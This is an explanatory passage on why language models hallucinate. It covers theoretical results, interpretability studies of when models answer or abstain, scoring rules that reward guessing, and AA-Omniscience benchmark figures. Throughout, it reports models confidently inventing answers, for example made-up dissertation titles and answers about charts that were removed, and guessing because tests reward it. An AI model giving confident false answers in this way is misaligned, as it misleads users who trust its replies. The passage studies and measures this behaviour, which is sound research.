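A model can also be badly suited to a task even when it has all the information it needs. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, predict each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will choose the wrong pronoun at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on.

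Chatbots that miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a similar problem, because they receive tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 got the count wrong, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word one letter at a time and correctly counted one D. If both models were trained on much the same text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing data can't have caused DeepSeek-V3's error.

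Some errors result from the text that precedes them. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names could complete it truthfully, and writers seldom stop mid-sentence to admit they don't know, so a base model is likely to make up names. A model can also produce its own opening that has no true completion, as ChatGPT did when it began the title of Kalai's thesis with "Boosting".

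Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to any model that fits the probabilities of language, whatever its architecture and whether or not it writes one token at a time. Writing one token at a time need not cause errors, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as probabilities for each next token. An ideal model would therefore take possible endings into account before choosing an opening. Kalai and Vempala accept that real transformers may fall short of this because their computation is limited, which would add to the errors that the theorem predicts.

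Other questions have answers that are too hard to compute. A well-encrypted message may fully determine the original text, but a model without the key may still be unable to recover it. "I don't know" is then the right reply, as it is when someone asks for a stranger's birthday.

### From base models to chatbots

A ChatGPT user can't use the theorem to estimate how many answers will be wrong. Most people never use a base model, and post-training changes the calibration that the proof relies on. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, but the model was less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala regard this loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer false statements. Nobody has published the once-seen rate for a commercial training set either, and it would be hard to measure because developers remove duplicate documents and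 the same fact can appear in many wordings.

The theorem explains only why models hallucinate before post-training. In a December 2025 talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because tests reward guessing.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors just by giving up calibration. They use "innovation" for the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model produces no falsehoods if it never innovates, but one that does innovate will almost certainly produce some, however much text it is trained on. This fits the birthday table, where the model that always said "1 January" was badly calibrated but still made new claims.

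Das and Srivastava's result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for sums and proofs, which a model can work out. The result is therefore a much greater concern for questions about strangers' birthdays than for calculations.

### Whether falsehoods are unavoidable

Several works claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. The broadest claim comes from a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises it, the proof compares a model with a function that gives the right answer to every input, and shows that no language model can match that function on every input. "I don't know" presumably counts as a failure whenever a right answer exists. If so, the proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that every model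 must state falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could use a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor chatbot, so the example doesn't show that a broadly useful system could avoid hallucinating.

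Some of the dispute is about definitions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident wrong answers, but found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it that way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that the way tests are scored raises it further. This guarantee is plausible for a model that has to answer every question, but much harder to defend for one that can decline to answer.

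Xing, in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, reads the OpenAI paper as proof that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable". The OpenAI paper says they are inevitable only for base models. Xing's commercial argument is stronger. Users want confident answers to any question, and a system that works out how sure it is before replying needs more computation than one that guesses. Xing therefore expects hallucinations to persist until business incentives change. They could well persist, even though it is mathematically possible to avoid them.

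Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the OpenAI account on different grounds. They argue that transformers model associations between tokens and have no contact with the world those tokens describe. Where the training data is sparse, a transformer fills the gap with whatever keeps the text coherent. On this view, it has no internal way to withhold an answer, and a learned "I don't know" is just another pattern of words. Better incentives would change how often the model produces that pattern but wouldn't give it a sound basis for doing so.

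Their criticism addresses only part of the OpenAI argument, since Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to pretraining, before any test score plays a role. For the user, a written "I don't know" is also enough, provided it appears at the right times. Whether models can produce it at the right times is an empirical question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This doesn't show how well they would do on open questions about obscure people, but it is evidence against the claim that a model's probabilities carry no information about whether its answer is right.

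As evidence, Ackermann and Emanuilov offer the Licensing Oracle, a system that checks a model's claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if they fail. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests. This shows that an outside check can work, but not that it is the only method that can. The system also resembles Kalai and colleagues' counterexample, which avoids falsehoods by consulting a database and declining to go beyond it.

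A more serious challenge to abstention comes from Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. In their idealised setting the training data is perfect, and the model may reject any statement it hasn't learned. It has only to recognise the facts it was taught, but with limited memory. Guo and Li show that if it accepts every true fact along with a share ε of false statements, it needs at least about

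log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

For example, with 5 bits per birthday, a model can reach an ε of 1/32. About 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person would then look as certain as the right one. For a person the model had never read about, about 11 dates would look just as certain. Getting below one wrong date per person takes about 8.5 bits per birthday, as much as storing the date itself.

Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, the best strategy under the kind of loss used in training is to stay confident about all the true facts and become equally confident about some false ones. They found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. If it also holds for ordinary facts in commercial models, telling a model to abstain when it is unsure won't catch these errors, because it is as confident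 in them as in true facts. A stricter confidence threshold would remove some false answers only by rejecting more true ones. The theory can't predict how common such errors are, because it doesn't establish how short of memory a commercial model is for any particular kind of fact.

### Breadth against validity

A model can also avoid falsehoods by saying less. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 using a game. Someone secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates that may be infinite. The player sees valid strings one at a time and never learns whether its own guesses are valid. The player can't always identify the language, as was proved in 1967, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the player can reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid.

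Suppose the game uses numbers instead of strings. The player has seen 12, 24, 36 and 60, and the hidden set is either the multiples of 2, of 3, of 4, of 6 or of 12. The player can't tell which, but any multiple of 12 is safe because it belongs to all five sets. If the hidden set is the even numbers, a player who names only multiples of 12 is always right but leaves out five-sixths of the set. A player who also says 14 includes more of the even numbers but is wrong if the hidden set is any of the other four.

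Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their method begins with broad output that includes mistakes, and narrows its range as it sees more examples. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed that for broad classes of languages, no method can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover all the valid ones it hasn't seen. For these languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or suffer mode collapse, which means leaving out some valid ones.

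Later work has made the trade-off look less severe. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method whose valid output always covers more than a negligible fraction of the language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method could not guarantee. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a fixed rate of errors. It shows that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of languages where that combination is achievable but no stricter one is. It is still not known how much extra breadth a given increase in errors makes possible.

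These results describe what happens after unlimited examples, so they give no error rate for a real model. They do help explain why abstention has a drawback. A chatbot that states only what appears many times in its training text will rarely be wrong, but it will also withhold many true things it could have said.

The trade-off arises partly because the player sees only valid examples. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about pretraining in OpenAI's blog post, noting that statements in the text aren't labelled true or false. In 2018, Kalai and three other researchers analysed a training method in which a judge, such as a person, can check whether a particular output is valid. The method keeps invalid output to a minimum with a reasonable number of examples, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. Labels also wouldn't help with facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues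 compare this to training a program on photographs of pets labelled with the animals' birthdays. However many photographs the program is trained on, it won't be able to tell a new pet's birthday from its picture.

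## How a model comes to answer or to say it does not know

A model that has not learned someone's birthday can avoid a false answer by saying so, but only if its computation distinguishes people it has learned about from people it hasn't. Researchers have found signals that make this distinction inside several models. The signals are crude, and their effect on the reply depends heavily on post-training.

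### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known to a model if it got at least two facts about that name right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the names in between.

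They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into more readable features, to search for features that respond to only one kind of name. They found features for each kind. One was active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". These two features worked for all four types of name, and the most general features were in the middle layers.

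To test whether these features affect the reply, the researchers changed the vector at the end of the name while the model was running:

*x* ← *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the vector, *d* is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tested the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature had the opposite effect in some cases. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened.

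On average, though, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced them much more, which is better evidence that the model relies on that direction in normal use. The vectors added to strengthen the features were about twice as long as the vectors they were added to, so those tests show the features' effects at extreme strength. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

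The features also affect recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the attention heads that extract facts attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more. Ferrando and colleagues found the features using the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

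A model that recognises names cannot necessarily report when it doesn't know one. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes". In another small Gemma chat model, they found a separate feature that gave some warning of errors. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the feature told them apart about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

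### When declining is the default

Researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the same 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They tested it with a name it didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". Asked in a chat message which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name.

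The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. A name also activates "unknown name" features unless something suppresses them. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name "Batkin", the model named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

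This arrangement can fail when a model has learned a name but not the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

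Partial familiarity with a name may therefore be riskier than no familiarity. Adam Kalai's name could have had the same effect in the dissertation trial, but nobody has traced how the answers were produced. The explanation of Claude's behavior is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

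### When answering is the default

Other models seem to start from the opposite position. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, with thinking turned off. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training text, and events after its training data ended. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined to answer 147.

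The model refused to answer 147 questions, all about recent events, and nearly all of them named a year. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, for example, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. A date in the question seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than the model being unable to answer correctly.

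Kazei could still predict a refusal from the model's internal vector before the model wrote anything. A simple classifier using that vector was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at separating refusals from wrong answers than the best classifier using only the question. One feature, which promotes the opening word "As" (as in "As of my knowledge cutoff"), was active in every refusal. A search of 32,768 features found no equivalent for invented answers, only features for topics and phrasing. In this model, inventing an answer looks like an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing.

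That finding comes from one dictionary of features, which accounted for only about half of the variation in the vectors, so a marker of invention could exist in the rest. The finding does fit the results of steering. Pushing the vector towards refusal made 97% of previously wrong replies open with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing the vector, worked about as well. A strong push the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction controls how the reply begins and has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

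The default also varies between models of similar ability. Kazei compared Qwen with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and all three got 30–32% of the questions right. Of the recent questions each model didn't get right, Llama declined 97.5%, Qwen declined 37%, and Gemma fell in between. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Llama 3's developers probed the model for questions it answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe such a stage. This explanation is likely, though the three families differ in many other ways.

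Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no definite answer and some about passages from which the answer was missing. Just before the first token of each reply, they calculated

Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token.

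The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The researchers then divided Δ into the contributions of each attention head and feed-forward layer. Typically, about 5% of these components accounted for the choice. The components that pushed Δ towards answering tended to come earlier, and Δ moved in that direction through roughly the first 80% of the layers. Those that pushed it towards declining mostly acted after that, often too weakly to reverse its sign.

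On one unanswerable question, the late layers of Qwen 3.5 4B shifted Δ towards declining, but it still ended at +3.25. At temperature 1, that makes the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best declining one. Across all the models, Δ favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

The models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones. Strengthening the late parts, which favour declining, up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't stop the unwarranted answers. The early parts, which favour answering, also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so when Nguyen and colleagues removed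 them, the models mostly switched from declining to answering.

### What post-training did to GPT-4's confidence

Base models already produce falsehoods, and developers can use post-training to teach them to abstain instead. But post-training can also damage a model's calibration, the match between the probabilities it gives to answers and how often those answers are right. Abstention depends on this match, and GPT-4 lost some of it. OpenAI's 2023 charts compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The average gap in the charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, is 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 afterwards.

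This can happen without the model losing any knowledge. Suppose that, on a certain type of question, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. Pretraining rewards a model for giving A a probability of 60%, because that matches the text. If the model draws its answers at random from those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but if it always chooses A, it will be right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

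The GPT-4 charts cover only one old model and one type of question, but Kazei's results on Qwen support the same conclusion. The model gave its chosen tokens an average probability of about 90% in correct replies and 86% in the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The made-up answers with the highest average probabilities reached about 95% per token.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could reward abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers are judged by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so models keep guessing.

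"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a guess may score higher than "I don't know" there too.

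They propose telling the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. With a threshold of *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Ordinary scoring would make the same answer worth +0.6.

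| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 0.5 (penalty 1) | Threshold 0.75 (penalty 3) | Threshold 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Teachers have long penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing, and some AI researchers have done the same. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, in the main tests as well as in special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and its developer has to pick one level of caution for every use.

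Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without instructions about guessing and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
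| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini chose well when to abstain. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but when the instruction made it answer nearly all the others, only about 9% of the additional answers were right. The model evidently had a useful signal of what it knew, but using that signal to abstain lowered its accuracy score.

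The same comparison shows a limit of the incentive argument. Developers can resist the pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the remaining hallucination comes from test scoring and how much from models' inaccurate estimates of whether their answers are correct.

Their other results suggest that misjudgement is a large part of it. They told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, as they should. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

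### Training a model to abstain or to state its confidence

A developer can put a penalty for overconfidence directly into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does this by having a model reason about a question and then give both an answer and a number for its confidence. The reward combines the usual point for a right answer with a Brier score for the stated confidence. In its simplest form, that is

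Reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, it gets 1 point when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.2. If it states 60%, it gets 0.84 when right and loses 0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. No other number does better. An honest statement of confidence earns *p*² on average, where *p* is the chance of being right, so the model also gains by finding a better answer.

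The paper reports that this improves both accuracy and calibration, whereas training only for right answers often worsens calibration and produces more wrong answers on other kinds of question. Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which answers are withheld, because the method doesn't withhold any itself. A higher cut-off will hide more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

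Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small network to decide whether the model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave such a network the separate contributions to Δ, which contain more information than their sum. The network's decisions were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for decisions based on the sign of Δ alone. The share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network also outperformed the sign of Δ by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training.

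Most of that gain came from declining fewer answerable questions. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the published averages imply, the network still let through answers to about 24% of the unanswerable ones, down from roughly 30%. The study's unanswerable questions were also limited to those that nobody could answer from the information available. A question about the title of Kalai's dissertation has an answer, so a model that doesn't know it needs to recognise a gap in its own memory, which the network wasn't trained to do.

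### Comparing repeated answers

Sampling offers another way to find out how sure a model is. If it has a firm grip on a fact, repeated draws should agree, and if it is guessing they should scatter. Comparing the exact words would not work, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, therefore groups the answers by meaning first, using a language model to judge which ones are equivalent. It then calculates

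H = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all the groups. Ten answers that all mean Canberra give an entropy of 0. Eight for Canberra and two for Sydney give 0.5. The three different titles that one chatbot gave for Kalai's dissertation would give 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers. The system can abstain whenever the entropy is above some limit.

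The method measures agreement, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is also 0. A model may repeat an error because it has learned a common misconception or because it consistently confuses one person with a more famous one.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of this check on SimpleQA in February 2026. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise it abstained. Their published scores imply the following percentages, before and after adding the check:

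| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined to answer a third of the questions without it. Most of the remaining errors are presumably ones that the model made twice, though it may also have wrongly classed some differing answers as agreeing. The check also removed between 3 and 13 right answers per 100 questions, and it required computation for a second answer and a comparison. Ordinary scoring discourages such a check because it lowered every model's accuracy.

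Repeating a question works much less well when the question has no answer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Farquhar's method, semantic entropy, separated answerable from unanswerable questions about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This was a hard test for the method because it was designed to catch answers that vary. A model that accepts a false premise may give the same reply every time, and a difficult but answerable question may get several different replies.

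### Questions about missing pictures

A model can also answer a question when the prompt is clearly missing the information it needs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The testers removed the images and left the questions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

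Missing knowledge can't explain o3's answers, because o3 needed no facts about the charts to detect that they were absent. Its training may have included many questions about images and rewarded only right answers, which would have done little to teach it to point out a missing image. GPT-5's much lower rate shows that a developer can largely correct this kind of guessing. However, detecting a missing picture is easier than detecting that a fact is absent from the weights, and GPT-5 still answered 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when nobody told it how its answers would be scored.

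## How often answers from memory are wrong

The error rate for answers from memory depends on how hard the questions are and how readily the model declines to answer. On one set of hard professional questions, the leading model in November 2026 got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest. A year earlier, the best models on a similar set were wrong almost as often as they were right.

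### How AA-Omniscience works

Both results come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the name of the Arkansas county where a 79-acre farm at the center of a 1963 court case was located.

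The model answers without a search tool or any documents. It is told to give only the answer and that, if it doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model gives each reply one of four grades. For a question about the energy content of coke, a fuel made from coal, the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

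The grader marks imprecise answers as incorrect but doesn't penalize hedged guesses. For example, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software. But if the question is who devised a thought experiment, and the reply is some form of "I don't know" followed by two possible names, it counts as not attempted.

Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from the grades:

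Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones, and *a* the questions the model declined to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered incorrectly.

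The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in the first results, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the first version with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics and uses the same three formulas.

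### The leaders in November 2026

A different model leads on each measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Cohere's Command A+ with 14%. These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

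Any two of the three figures are enough to work out the third. For Carbon, if *c* and *i* now stand for shares of all questions,

*c* − *i* = 0.54 and *i* = 0.11 × (1 − *c*).

Solving these gives *c* = 0.65 / 1.11, or about 59%, and *i* of about 5%. The same method works for Fable 5.1:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partially right | 37% | 10% |
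| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 7% | 24% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The fifth row is probably the most useful to someone reading an answer. On questions this hard, about one in 14 of Carbon's definite answers is wrong, compared with about one in four of Fable 5.1's. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 could be the better choice for someone who checks every answer anyway, but the worse one for someone who doesn't.

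The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one. Under that rule, Carbon would score about 56 and Fable 5.1 about 57. The published figures are rounded, so that difference is too small to rank one above the other.

The Claude scores may also include some answers from other models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its wider set of tests on Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's software sent about 8% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 because a safety filter had flagged them. Many of the flagged tasks were scientific questions. The v1.1 page labels its Claude entries as using the same arrangement.

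### Misreading the hallucination rate

Fable 5.1 gives wrong answers to 22% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is higher, at 69%, because that rate covers only the 32% of questions it gets less than fully right, and 69% of 32% is 22%.

High rates of this kind have made headlines. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% on the first version of the test, which TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly explained as a tendency to make something up when the model doesn't know. The model got 54% of the questions right, so its wrong answers were 91% of the remaining 46%, or about 42% of the total. Other coverage has confused the two figures. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as a share of all answers but reports a rate of 88% beside an accuracy of 54%, which can't both be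 shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%.

A low figure can mislead too. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports a rate well below the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for Carbon on its own page. The 4.2% might be the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, though the published scores imply a slightly higher share, between 4.3% and 4.8%. It might also be Argon's rate, which rounds to 4%, mistakenly attributed to Carbon. The 11% is the safer figure to use.

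A model can have a low hallucination rate, even a correctly measured one, and still recall few facts. Near the end of the first version's run, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When it couldn't give the right answer, it almost never gave a wrong one. But a model that small can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question.

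Claude 4.5 Haiku is a less extreme case. Its rate of 26% was among the lowest in November 2025, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

### How scores changed in a year

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the test came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and by the end of the first version GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Some results from that year, all on the first version, show where the gains came from:

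| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

(The shares of wrong answers, and the net scores for GPT-5 and Fable 5.1, follow from the published figures.)

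Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview improved on Gemini 3 Pro almost entirely by declining to answer more often. In a later listing by Artificial Analysis, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. But the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and its net score was 20 points higher.

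Anthropic's gains came mainly from accuracy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. A model that answers more questions correctly can guess more often on the rest and still score higher. Sometimes the two effects cancel out. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), so their net scores were level.

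Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Larger models therefore don't reliably guess less, which fits the previous section's account of abstention, where how often a model declined to answer depended heavily on its post-training.

Developers now have a somewhat stronger reason to work on getting models to decline questions they can't answer. Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall model ranking on AA-Omniscience accuracy and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. Right answers still count for more, but a wrong guess now lowers a model's score.

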